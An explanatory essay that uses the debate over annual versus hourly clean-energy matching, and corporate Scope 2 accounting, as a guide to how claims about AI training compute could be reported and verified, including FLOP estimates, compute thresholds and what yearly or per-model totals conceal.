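# Hourly and annual clean-energy matching as a guide to verifying AI developers' claims about compute use

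## What clean-energy claims and compute claims consist of

Large technology companies publish yearly figures for the electricity they use and the share of it that came from clean sources. Those that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also make claims about computation, or "compute", such as how much work their chips did to produce a model, or that no model took more than some limit. Outsiders cannot check either kind of claim by visiting a data centre, because they cannot see which power station feeds it or tell from the racks whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Both kinds of claim therefore depend on records, and on rules about what the records must contain.

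Companies and their critics have argued over the energy rules for about two decades. Compute accounting has barely begun, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that it has no generally accepted standard, while money, energy and carbon emissions all do. The energy rules are permissive and mostly deal with companies that report truthfully, whereas many proposals for verifying compute assume an operator who may lie. The energy dispute is therefore probably a better guide to wording a compute claim than to catching a false one. This judgement and the other parallels between the two fields are inferences from reading the two literatures side by side, as neither makes the comparison in full.

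### How electricity becomes "clean" on paper

Coal plants, wind farms and reactors feed the same grid, and every customer draws on the mixture. The Center for Resource Solutions' *Renewable Energy Certificates (RECs)* explains that there is then no way to know which plant supplied which customer. A company that signs a contract with a distant wind farm gets the same electricity as a neighbour who signed nothing. Saying that the company "uses wind power" means that it owns the right to claim the wind farm's output, so somebody has to record who owns those rights.

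Clean-energy accounts use energy attribute certificates as their unit. These are called renewable energy certificates (RECs) in the United States and guarantees of origin in Europe. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defines a REC as the property rights to the environmental, social and other non-power attributes of renewable generation. A plant receives one certificate for each megawatt-hour (MWh) it generates and delivers to the grid, and it can sell the certificate and the electricity to different buyers. An electronic registry holds basic information about each megawatt-hour and, according to EPA's *Energy Attribute Tracking Systems*, ensures that only one organisation holds the certificate at a time. The certificate may be resold several times, but an owner who wants to base a claim on it retires it in the registry, after which nobody can sell it or use it again.

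Some buyers get the certificate together with the electricity, often under a long contract, in which case the certificate is called "bundled". Others buy the certificate alone. David Patterson, a computer architect at Google and Berkeley, writes in a post for SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, that these unbundled certificates are cheap and that a buyer can use them anywhere on the same continent at any time of the year. He cites figures for 2023 in which they accounted for 58% of Amazon's total energy, 53% of Microsoft's and none of Google's. Even if a company's certificates add up to its electricity use, buying them may not have caused anyone to build a wind farm.

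### One electricity bill, two totals

Corporate carbon reports sort emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 is what a company's own boilers and vehicles emit, and Scope 3 is what its suppliers and customers emit. Scope 2 is the emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heat and cooling that a company buys and uses, according to *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, an explainer from the GHG Protocol, whose rules most of these reports follow.

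Companies calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways. The location-based method multiplies consumption by the local grid's average emission rate, regardless of what certificates or contracts the company has bought. The market-based method takes those purchases into account. Each megawatt-hour covered by a certificate gets the emission rate of the plant the certificate came from, which is zero for a wind farm. The rest gets the rate of the residual mix, which is the electricity nobody has claimed. The residual mix is usually dirtier than the grid average because it excludes the clean electricity that others have claimed.

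Suppose a data centre in West Virginia uses 100,000 MWh in a year. According to Patterson's SIGARCH post, the state's coal-heavy electricity emits about 840 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per MWh, so the location-based total is 84,000 tonnes. The operator then buys and retires certificates for 90,000 MWh from wind farms elsewhere in the country. Those 90,000 MWh count as zero emissions in the market-based total. If the residual mix is 900 kg per MWh (a figure assumed for this example), the remaining 10,000 MWh bring that total to 9,000 tonnes. Both totals are correct for the same electricity use, and they differ only because the accounting methods differ.

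Real reports show gaps of the same order. Alphabet, Google's parent company, put its Scope 2 emissions for 2025 at 15,148,700 tonnes by the location-based method and 2,815,000 by the market-based one. Both figures appear in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, dated June 2026, along with the statement that Alphabet procured 100% of its electricity from renewable sources. Alphabet can report both 100% renewable electricity and 2.8 million tonnes of market-based emissions because the percentage is calculated globally. It divides a year's renewable megawatt-hours, including the renewable part of the local grids, by a year's consumption everywhere, whereas the market-based method requires certificates from the same market as the consumption. Two thirds of the market-based emissions arise in Asia and the Pacific, where the market-based figure (1,882,600 tonnes) is not far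 below the location-based one (2,246,900). Surplus purchases elsewhere probably make up for the shortfall in this region when the percentage is calculated, but cannot reduce the region's market-based emissions.

### Chips, hours and operations

To train a model, a developer runs data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference means using the finished model, with its parameters fixed. Both usually run on the same kinds of chip, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), so a log showing that a chip was busy is not enough to distinguish training from inference.

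The simplest unit of compute is the chip-hour, one AI chip in use for one hour. A thousand chips working for 370 hours make 370,000 chip-hours. This measures access to hardware, and it is a poor basis for comparing a fast chip with a slow one. The usual unit for the work itself is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that neural networks perform in vast numbers. A formula connects the two:

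FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak rate is the most operations per second it could perform in theory, and utilisation is the fraction of that rate it achieves in practice. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the EU's AI Act include a worked example for an unnamed language model whose documentation reports 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.33 × 10⁹ chip-seconds. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%. Multiplying the chip-seconds by the peak rate and the utilisation gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which the Commission reports as 6.5 × 10²³.

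The number of chips and the hours they ran come from ordinary logs, but utilisation and peak rate are less certain. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, reports that utilisation in language-model training is typically between 20% and 60%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for earlier calculations to finish. Over that range, the same 370,000 chip-hours could amount to anywhere from 2.6 × 10²³ to 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The peak rate also depends on the number format, since a chip typically performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A figure in chip-hours therefore gives only a rough estimate of FLOP unless the developer also reports the utilisation and peak rate.

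Training compute can also be estimated without hardware data, as a cross-check. Passing one token (a word or a fragment of one) through a model takes roughly two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, this formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵. By the hardware formula, the 16,384 H100s Meta used would have needed about 67 days at an assumed utilisation of 40%, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues describe as usual for the largest runs. They report that the two methods generally agree and differ by a factor of two at most.

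### Four kinds of compute claim

The easiest claim to check is an amount, such as "this model took 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP", because the evidence concerns one run and the developer can hand over the logs.

Laws and proposed treaties set limits on training compute or attach duties to them, so a developer may want to show that none of its training runs exceeded a given limit. This kind of claim is harder to prove, because even accurate records of every run the developer discloses don't rule out an undisclosed run above the limit. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for building verification into the hardware around AI chips, the developer has to provide verified records of all the workloads in its data centres, show that none of them contributed to a run above the limit, and show that the recorded computation adds up to the data centres' total capacity.

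Claims of absence ("this cluster did no training") raise the same problem of completeness. The proposal's example is an operator who uses many chips for simulations unrelated to AI and combines a month's records into a statement that the chips did no AI work. Nobody disputes that the chips were busy, so verifying the statement depends largely on how the verifier classifies the workloads. If the operator claims only that the chips took no part in a *large* training run, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests showing instead that the hardware is incapable of one. For instance, small groups of chips with slow connections to the outside cannot exchange data fast enough to train a big model together.

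Other compute claims are shares, such as "a fifth of our computing capacity went to safety research". This share depends on two amounts and a definition of safety research. Shares are the compute claims most similar to clean-energy claims, which are usually percentages too, but the denominators come from different sources. Alphabet calculates its electricity consumption largely from utility bills, invoices and meter readings, and a utility wants payment for every megawatt-hour. Where a developer rents its chips, the cloud provider's billing data could provide a similar check. Erben and colleagues note that this independent check is worth less when the developer and cloud provider are closely integrated or belong to the same company, as at Google.

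### The parts of a claim

A testable claim about clean energy or compute has five parts: a quantity, a period, a boundary that defines which sites and activities count, an instrument (the record that backs the claim) and a verifier. Alphabet's clean-energy percentage has all five. A compute ceiling would also need them, but several have not yet been settled.

| Part | Alphabet's "100% renewable" for 2025 | A developer's claim that no training run passed a limit |
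|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Renewable MWh divided by MWh consumed | FLOP in the largest run |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2025 | The whole of each run, which may straddle two reporting years |
| Boundary | Data centres, offices and other sites worldwide under Alphabet's operational control | Every site where the developer runs work, plus a rule on which computation counts as training |
| Instrument | Certificates and contracts, on-site generation, renewable power in local grids | Chip logs, cloud bills, or signed records of each job ("workload receipts") |
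| Verifier | Ernst & Young | A regulator, a treaty partner or a trusted third party |

Many published compute figures lack some of these parts. For example, "370,000 H100 hours" is a quantity with no stated boundary, so a reader cannot tell whether it includes failed attempts. CSET notes that developers who report final training figures usually leave out previous runs.

A verifier can also do rather little checking. Ernst & Young gave Alphabet "limited assurance", the weaker of two standard levels. The firm mainly applied analytical procedures, questioned the people responsible and studied the systems that produce the data. It stated that it was not aware of any material changes needed for the figures to meet the stated criteria. It also warned that different acceptable measurement techniques can produce materially different results.

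### Permissive rules and hostile operators

Such a review suits a field in which the main complaint is about the criteria themselves. The GHG Protocol acknowledges that companies routinely match their consumption with same-year certificates from anywhere in a national or multi-country market. In its example, a retailer uses power around the clock, buys certificates only from solar farms, and claims to run on 100% renewable electricity, even at night. The retailer is not lying, and an auditor who traced every certificate would find nothing wrong, so fixing the problem requires a different rule. The GHG Protocol has proposed matching certificates to consumption hour by hour, within regions where the power could plausibly reach the buyer. After a public consultation, it is revising that draft and exploring whether to offer several reporting approaches.

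Much of the compute literature assumes a different kind of opponent. It calls the operator whose claim is under examination the prover, and the party that examines the claim the verifier. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the prover controls the machine's workload, number formats, clock speeds and idle states, and may want to run undeclared computation. The verifier has a trustworthy power meter outside the chips but cannot see what happens inside them. *Training Witnesses* (2026) assumes an even more hostile adversary, a trainer who controls the training script, data, memory and storage and tries to produce a record that contains forged information but passes inspection. The design relies on the trainer being unable to break standard cryptography.

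Inflating declared compute is a form of cheating with no obvious counterpart in carbon reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a prover may claim to have run a job more times than it did, or submit code padded with calculations that it never carries out. If the verifier checks that declared work fills the available chip-hours, this inflation can hide an undeclared run. A company has no similar reason to overstate its electricity use, because doing so would raise its reported emissions.

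European practice on compute is closer to the energy model, so the contrast is not absolute. The European Commission lets providers choose any method that is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30%, and expects them to document their assumptions. Erben and colleagues worry about providers who under-report a run or fail to declare it, and suggest that a regulator compare the estimate based on hardware with the one based on parameters and tokens. They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, but concede that this would not detect fraud. The provider supplies the inputs to both estimates, so a careful liar could make them agree. Even an honest provider's estimates may differ by a factor of two.

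Stricter methods can also cast suspicion on honest operators. A verifier might re-run part of the declared work and compare the results, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, large-scale training often depends on the particular hardware and its random behaviour. A mismatch therefore does not prove that the operator lied.

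## Annual and hourly matching of clean electricity

The retailer in the GHG Protocol's example can claim to run on solar power at night because annual matching adds up a year's purchases and a year's consumption before comparing them. Hourly matching compares them hour by hour, then adds up the results. The same purchases can score 100% under annual matching and 33% under hourly matching. Researchers disagree about whether companies that match hourly cut emissions by more, and whether the extra cost is worth it.

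### The two formulas

Let C be a company's electricity consumption in hour t, and G the clean generation it has bought for that hour. Then:

annual score = min(1, ΣG / ΣC)

hourly score = Σ min(G, C) / ΣC

Both sums run over the 8,760 hours of a year. The first formula caps the score at 100% even if a company buys more than it uses, and a surplus in one hour can make up for a shortfall in any other. The second takes the smaller of G and C in each hour, so generation beyond that hour's consumption does not raise the score. The hourly score can therefore never exceed the annual score.

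Suppose a data centre draws a constant 100 MW, and its owner buys the output of a solar farm that delivers 300 MW for eight hours a day and nothing for the other sixteen. Consumption and generation both come to 2,400 MWh a day, so the annual score is 100%. In the eight sunny hours, the farm covers all 800 MWh of the data centre's consumption, and its other 1,600 MWh are surplus. Hourly matching doesn't count the surplus, so the hourly score is 800 / 2,400, or 33%.

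A second identical solar farm would leave the hourly score at 33%, because it would also produce nothing at night. The owner needs a source that can generate at night, such as wind or nuclear power, or a way to store the surplus. With the original farm, a lossless 1,600 MWh battery would raise the score to 100%.

### How Google counts the grid mix

In 2020 Google set a goal of matching its electricity use with carbon-free electricity in every hour, on every grid where it operates, by 2030. It published its method in *24/7 Carbon-Free Energy* (2021). Carbon-free electricity includes nuclear power as well as renewables.

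Google's score differs from the plain hourly formula because it also gives credit for clean power that Google did not buy. As Canary Media's *Google and others have committed to 24/7 carbon-free energy* explains, a data centre on a grid with 20% carbon-free power starts the hour with a score of 20%, and Google's own contracts add to that. If f is the grid's carbon-free share in an hour, the score is roughly:

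Google's score = Σ [min(G, C) + f × (C − min(G, C))] / ΣC

If the grid in the solar example is 40% carbon-free at all times, the data centre gets credit for 800 MWh of its own solar power and for 40% of the remaining 1,600 MWh. The total is 1,440 MWh, or 60% of its consumption. A neighbour that had bought no clean power of its own would score 40%.

Counting the grid mix has some merit, since a data centre in a region full of hydropower does use fairly clean electricity. But two companies can then claim the same megawatt-hour, one through its contract to buy it and the other, a neighbour, through its share of the grid mix. In *Untangling Carbon-free Energy Attribution and Carbon Intensity Estimation for Carbon-aware Computing*, Maji, Bashir and colleagues (2023) examined data for 123 regions and found that such double counting could affect up to 66% of renewable energy. Contracts are often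 private, so the services that publish grid mixes cannot easily subtract what companies have already claimed.

*24/7 by 2030* (2020) gave Google's first worldwide figures. In 2019 the company bought as much renewable electricity as it used, so its annual score was 100%, but its hourly score was 61%. The grid mix alone would have given it an hourly score of 39%, so purchases equal to its entire consumption added only 22 points. Hourly scores at individual sites ranged from 3% in Singapore, where most electricity comes from natural gas, to 96% in Oklahoma, where Google buys a lot of wind power.

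Google calculated that its site in Chile would have scored 42% without any contracts. An 80 MW solar contract raised this to 63%. Google then agreed to buy from another 35 MW of solar and 90 MW of wind, and expected the mixture to raise the score above 90% because the wind there blows when the sun isn't shining.

### Matched totals and rising emissions

Google's hourly score has hardly changed since then. It was 67% in 2020 (Google presentation, 2021), and it rose from 64% to 66% in 2024, according to Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025). For 2025, S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026) gives 65%, with a low of 13% in Asia and the Pacific. The annual score stayed at 100% throughout. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Google's chief sustainability officer, Brandt (2026), reports nine consecutive years of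 full annual matching and now calls the 2030 goal "intentionally aspirational".

Unmatched electricity use can grow even when the hourly matching percentage holds steady. S&P Global puts the consumption of Google's data centres at 42 terawatt-hours (TWh, or millions of MWh) in 2025, 38.4% more than the year before. If 65% of that had a carbon-free match in the same hour, about 15 TWh did not, up from about 10 TWh in 2024. Google's market-based Scope 2 emissions fell by 3% over the same year, so the large increase in unmatched use is visible only in the hourly figures.

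Google's total emissions rose by 18% in 2025, as Axios reported in *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), and ESG Dive puts them 81% above their 2019 level. The rise does not prove that annual matching failed, because about 80% of Google's emissions come from its supply chain, including the manufacture of chips and servers, and clean-electricity purchases for its data centres do little to reduce those. Amazon also matched its energy use with clean power and still saw its emissions rise, as Holder (2026) reports in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*. The same caution applies to Amazon, because a matched total covers only purchased electricity and Amazon also has a supply chain and a delivery business.

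### What hourly buying does to a European grid

Whether purchases reduce emissions depends on what would have happened without them, which nobody can observe. Researchers therefore use models that calculate the cheapest set of power stations to build and run for a given demand. They solve the model with and without the corporate purchases, and the difference in emissions is the estimated effect.

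In *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts…*, a study of round-the-clock clean-energy buying, Riepin and Brown (2023) did this for the whole European grid, divided into 37 zones. They assumed that, in one zone at a time, a tenth of commercial and industrial demand followed either annual matching or hourly matching with a target score between 80% and 100%. The score counted the grid mix, as Google's does. Under either rule, buyers had to contract with new plants in their own zone, so the annual version was much stricter than buying cheap certificates from far away. The model used three-hour steps to keep the calculation manageable.

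Their main example is Ireland in 2025, where the participating companies draw 220 MW. With no clean-energy purchases, carbon-free electricity would cover 54% of their demand, and each kilowatt-hour would cause 177 grams of carbon dioxide emissions. Annual matching raises the share to 83% and cuts emissions to 60 grams per kilowatt-hour. It does much better here than in the solar example because the companies buy a mixture of wind and solar, and the carbon-free electricity they draw from the grid counts toward their share. An hourly target therefore improves on annual matching only if it is set above about 85%.

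Hourly targets up to 95% cost only slightly more than annual matching, but 98% cost 54% more, and the final 2% more than doubled the cost. To cover every hour with wind, solar and batteries, the companies had to contract for up to 4.0 GW of wind and solar capacity, against 1.3 GW under annual matching. Most of that capacity is for occasional long spells with little wind or sun. Covering every hour cost 42% more than annual matching if the companies could also store energy as hydrogen in underground salt caverns, and 15% more if they could also use carbon-free plants that run on demand, such as advanced nuclear reactors or gas plants that capture their carbon. These two figures depend on cost assumptions for technology that is not yet in commercial use.

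The purchases also reduced emissions across the grid. In Ireland, 100% hourly matching cut power-sector emissions by 0.6 million tonnes a year, or 14%. In Germany, annual matching cut them by 11.1 million tonnes and hourly matching by up to 14 million, so annual matching achieved about four fifths of the reduction. Riepin and Brown attribute the additional reduction to two mechanisms. Buyers who meet their own demand with clean power on windless evenings reduce the need to start up gas plants. They also sell surplus clean power to other customers, which can displace fossil generation, although the model limits these sales to 20% of the buyers' annual demand.

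### Why annual matching did almost nothing in the American West

Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2023), including the Princeton energy researcher Jesse Jenkins, reached a much less favourable conclusion about annual matching. Their paper, *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, modelled the western United States in 2030, with 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand in either California or Wyoming and Colorado taking part. As in the European study, only new plants in the buyers' own region counted, but annual matching still had zero or almost zero long-run effect on emissions.

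A company that needs to match a yearly total buys whatever is cheapest, which in this model was solar power in California and wind in Wyoming and Colorado. The new solar farms all generate at about the same time, which pushes down the midday price. Other developers, who would have built solar farms without a corporate contract, then find it less profitable and build fewer. Even with the company's new solar farm, the grid has about as much solar power as it would have had anyway, and the gas plants run as before.

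Hourly matching largely avoided this, because it forces buyers to supply clean power in hours when fossil plants would normally be cheaper. Buyers chose more varied portfolios, such as solar with batteries and a little wind and geothermal power in California. At the highest targets, they turned to newer storage and generation technology that nobody in the model would otherwise have built. Xu and colleagues found that hourly matching cut emissions significantly, but buyers paid a premium that could exceed $20 per MWh. Annual matching cost buyers almost nothing extra, which is consistent with its having little effect.

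These results depend on policy. The model included the generous tax credits of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, under which developers would have built a lot of wind and solar power anyway. When Xu and colleagues added a law requiring 80% clean electricity across the system, annual matching became the cheapest way to cut emissions further, though the cuts were modest.

Much of the difference between the two studies may come from how they treat other developers. Christian and Steinsultz (2025) report in *Impact Accounting and Hourly Matching*, a review for the environmental non-profit WattTime, that Riepin and Brown first solve their model without the participating companies and then add those companies' demand and purchases. The purchases then cannot displace plants that others would have built, so each one is additional by assumption. In the American model, other developers respond to the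 purchases by building less. Both studies favour strict hourly matching over annual matching, but the size of its advantage depends on how many of the purchased plants others would have built anyway.

### The case for counting tonnes

Another school of thought rejects matching by the megawatt-hour altogether. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever and whenever it is emitted, but a megawatt-hour of clean power prevents more emissions where it displaces coal than where it displaces solar power. Proponents therefore argue that a company aiming to limit warming should pay for clean power where and when it prevents the most emissions, even if that is on another continent from its data centres.

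Supporters call this emissions matching or carbon matching. It relies on marginal emission rates, which estimate how much emissions change when demand or clean supply changes slightly at a given place and time. The company adds up the emissions its consumption causes and subtracts those its purchases avoid. Suppose the data centre in the earlier example causes 0.4 tonnes of emissions per MWh, and a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid avoids 0.8. The owner could offset a day's consumption of 2,400 MWh by buying 1,200 MWh from the solar farm. According to Xu and colleagues, Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors have announced plans to buy clean electricity this way.

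Meta let WattTime test all three methods on its data centres' consumption for 2023, which was more than 14 TWh. The results appear in WattTime's *How carbon accounting approaches do (or don't) reveal real-world impacts* (2025):

| Method | Meta's result for 2023 |
|---|---|
| No credit for purchases (location-based) | about 5 million tonnes |
| Annual matching (market-based) | 733 tonnes |
| Hourly matching, with the grid mix | 79% |
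| Hourly matching, Meta's own purchases only | 59% |
| Emissions matching | 8.12 million tonnes caused, 7.35 million avoided, about 770,000 left |

Meta bought about as many megawatt-hours as it used, but its wind and solar farms tended to generate at times and in places where the grid was already fairly clean. WattTime found large differences even within one Midwestern grid region, where a wind farm in Michigan avoided 594 kg of emissions per MWh and one in Iowa avoided 485 kg.

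The case study also contains a good argument against using the hourly score to guide investment. Meta scored 92% in that Midwestern region and 56% in California, so it could raise its average most easily by buying more clean electricity in California. Buying there would do less good than buying in the Midwest, because the Midwestern grid emits more than twice as much carbon per megawatt-hour and California sometimes has more solar power than it can use.

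Christian and Steinsultz extend this argument to the whole world. They compare two ways of spending about $4.6 billion a year on clean power. Local hourly matching avoids 45 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Letting buyers choose projects anywhere avoids 211 million tonnes, with most of the investment going to Asia. They also cite modelling by He and colleagues of five American utilities and grid regions, in which avoiding a tonne cost $13 under emissions matching and between $77 and $161 under hourly matching.

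Riepin and Brown's results offer some support for putting location first. Perfect hourly matching cut emissions by about 572 kg for each megawatt-hour of participating demand in Poland in 2025, and by less than 4 kg in western Denmark in 2030. Part of that gap arises because all the grids become cleaner over the five years between the two cases. Still, Christian and Steinsultz calculate from the same study that annual matching in Poland in 2025 avoided about two and a half times as much per megawatt-hour as perfect hourly matching in Ireland. By 2030 the advantage shrank to 32%.

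The cost of hourly matching could also reduce participation. In WattTime's model of the United States, hourly scores of 90%, 98% and 100% cost 2.0, 3.1 and 4.1 times as much as annual matching without a location rule. Companies buy clean energy voluntarily, so some would presumably stop if it cost more. Christian and Steinsultz estimate that if a 10% rise in price cut participation by more than about 2%, perfect hourly matching would avoid less carbon in total than the annual rule does now. Nobody has measured how these buyers respond to price. WattTime takes its estimates from similar markets, where the corresponding drop was between 5% and just under 10%, and this is probably the weakest part of the argument. The argument is also weaker against a target of 90% or 95% than against one of 100%.

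### Where the two sides miss each other

The Princeton study also tested emissions matching and found it as ineffective as annual matching. Xu and colleagues object that the usual short-run marginal emission rates treat the set of power stations as fixed. In California, a gas plant often adjusts when demand changes, so the short-run rate suggests that a new solar farm will displace gas. Over several years, the new farm mostly displaces other solar farms, and the gas plant keeps running. WattTime's case study of Meta is open to this objection, since it used only short-run rates; long-run rates were not available for most locations.

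But in the Princeton model, all buyers, including those matching emissions, had to buy clean power in their own region. Xu and colleagues chose this to keep the three strategies comparable, and acknowledge that supporters of emissions matching see the option to buy from distant, dirtier grids as one of its main attractions. Their result counts against emissions matching within the western United States, but does not show what would happen if a Californian company paid for a wind farm in India.

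WattTime's global study does allow such purchases, and its emission rates include an estimate of which plants get built as well as which ones run. However, according to its web page, WattTime's *Impact Accounting and Hourly Matching* assumes that all the purchased plants are new and fully additional. This assumption leaves out the effect that made most of the difference in the Princeton model. If developers in India were going to build the wind farm anyway, the 211 million tonnes would shrink, but we can't tell from the study by how much. No study here tests distant purchases while also letting other developers respond, so the central disagreement is unresolved.

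The funding matches the companies' own strategies fairly closely. Google, which has committed to hourly matching, supported Riepin with a research grant. The Climate Breakthrough foundation provided most of the money for WattTime's review, and WattTime names Apple and Meta among the others that provided funding or support. Meta also hired WattTime for the case study and sponsored separate modelling of California by E3, an energy consultancy. These funding ties don't make the results wrong, and readers can inspect the disputed assumptions. But someone who read only one side's studies would think the question much more settled than the evidence supports.

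The camps are less separate in practice. WattTime helped Google assemble the grid data for its first hourly scores. Google said in 2021 that it assessed possible projects by both the cost per point of improvement in its hourly score and the cost per tonne of emissions avoided.

### What an hourly match establishes

A high hourly score from a company's own purchases is good evidence that enough clean power was being generated on the same regional grid while the company was using electricity. It does not establish deliverability, meaning that the power could have reached the company, because power lines within a region can be congested.

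A company can score well without having caused any of the generation. Steinsultz (2025), in *Hourly matching without additionality has little to no impact on emissions reductions*, modelled Europe in 2030 and let buyers count existing wind, solar, nuclear and hydroelectric plants. Europe will have so much clean power by then that buyers could reach 90% just by claiming existing generation, with no benefit to the climate. Even at 100%, according to WattTime, they avoided only 4 million tonnes of emissions, while their consumption caused 62 million. The large savings in the earlier studies came from combining hourly matching with a rule that the plants be new. The GHG Protocol's hourly proposal has no such rule.

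An hourly account can improve while emissions rise. WattTime simulated a grid-connected battery in California that charged and discharged to minimise its owner's hourly carbon footprint, calculated from the grid's average emission rate. The calculated footprint fell, but actual emissions rose by an estimated 3,509 tonnes. Even in an hour when the average rate is low, a gas plant may increase its output to meet the extra demand from charging the battery.

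The energy studies do not discuss computation, but a similar limit probably applies to it. If an AI developer reported its chip use by the hour, a verifier could see bursts of activity that would not be visible in a yearly total. But the verifier could not tell from the timestamps alone whether the chips were used for training or inference, or whether a pledge to use computation for safety research had changed anything.

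## What yearly and per-model totals of AI compute conceal

Yearly compute totals have a weakness similar to that of annual matching. They don't show which operations went into the same model, and a verifier needs to know this to check a limit on training compute.

### One total, three different years

Take a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that runs all year at 40% utilisation. By the hardware formula, the yearly total is:

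20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The owner might have trained one large model. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for about 146 days and leave the rest of the year for smaller work. Such a run would exceed the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so could pose systemic risks, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Erben and colleagues recommend raising that threshold to 10²⁶.

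Or researchers might have split the cluster into 100 groups of 200 chips, with each group finishing an experiment about once a week. By the end of the year they would have run 5,000 experiments, each using 5 × 10²² FLOP, 2,000 times less than the large run.

The owner might instead have trained no models and used the cluster all year to answer customers' questions with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At two operations per parameter, each token takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the cluster would have processed roughly 300 trillion tokens.

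All three owners would report 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 175 million chip-hours. The example is slightly simplified, because utilisation differs between kinds of work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, note that inference and experiments usually achieve lower utilisation than a final training run. A verifier with both totals could calculate the average utilisation, but it would be only a weak hint about the mix of work, since many different mixtures produce the same average.

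The length of the large run is also uncertain. For pre-training, Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15% to 35% on the H800, a chip with the same peak rate as the H100 but slower memory and connections. The large run would take 234 days at 25% utilisation and more than a year at 15%.

Twenty thousand chips is a small cluster by current standards. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. At 40% utilisation, 1.74 million H100s would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be less than half a percent of that. At the same utilisation, the gap between the ends of the interval is equivalent to more than a hundred such runs a year, so an outsider can't detect a single run from an estimate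 of the total.

### What each level of reporting leaves out

A developer could report its computation in more detail than a yearly total. In the table below, a run is one stretch of training, and a job is a piece of work that scheduling software starts on a set of chips. A long run may consist of many jobs, because chips fail and engineers have to restart the work.

| Level | A possible entry for the cluster | What a reader cannot learn from it |
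|---|---|---|
| Company-year | 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the year | Whether one run took a large part of it |
| Model | Model A took 10²⁶ FLOP | How much went to each phase of training |
| Run | Model A's pre-training took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 117 days | Who used the model afterwards, and for what |
| Job | 2,000 chips served model A for 90 days | Whether the purpose changed during the 90 days |
| Minute | 2,000 chips ran at 38% utilisation at 14:03 | Which run or job the work belonged to |

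A company's yearly compute total can hide a single large training run, which is the most serious omission for a compute ceiling. The trend in the total is little help, because capacity and run size can move in opposite directions. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation. Epoch AI observed that companies kept building data centres over the same period.

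A yearly figure also hides when the computing happened. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet an OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data-centre capacity at the end of that year at about three quarters of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year. Epoch also lists cheaper chips, less power-efficient chips and differences in accounting as possible explanations. The yearly spending figures aren't enough to tell which is right.

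A model's total compute does not show how much went to pre-training and how much to reinforcement learning, so two models with the same total may have been trained quite differently. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and its parameters are adjusted to raise its scores. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, among companies making reasoning models, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it allocated compute.

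The split between pre-training and reinforcement learning also depends on whether compute is measured in FLOP or chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training, with a range of 5% to 20% in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix. If reinforcement learning accounts for 20% of a model's training FLOP and runs at 5% utilisation, while pre-training accounts for the rest and runs at 30%, reinforcement learning takes up 60% of the chip-hours. A developer could then truthfully describe reinforcement learning as either a fifth of the training compute or most of it.

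Even a complete record of training runs omits what a developer does with a model between training and release. Staff may already be using the model to speed up their research while nobody outside the company can test it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. In a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's daily use climbs from around $150 in July to roughly $600 by late August. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending figures do not identify the model, but job records that named it would settle the question.

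Job records can also conceal changes in how chips are used if a job runs for a long time. A set of chips might serve customers for a month and then spend two months generating training data for a new model, all within one job labelled "inference". Readings taken every minute might reveal the change, since customer traffic tends to rise and fall over the day and generating training data need not. But the verifier would still have to find out why the pattern had changed.

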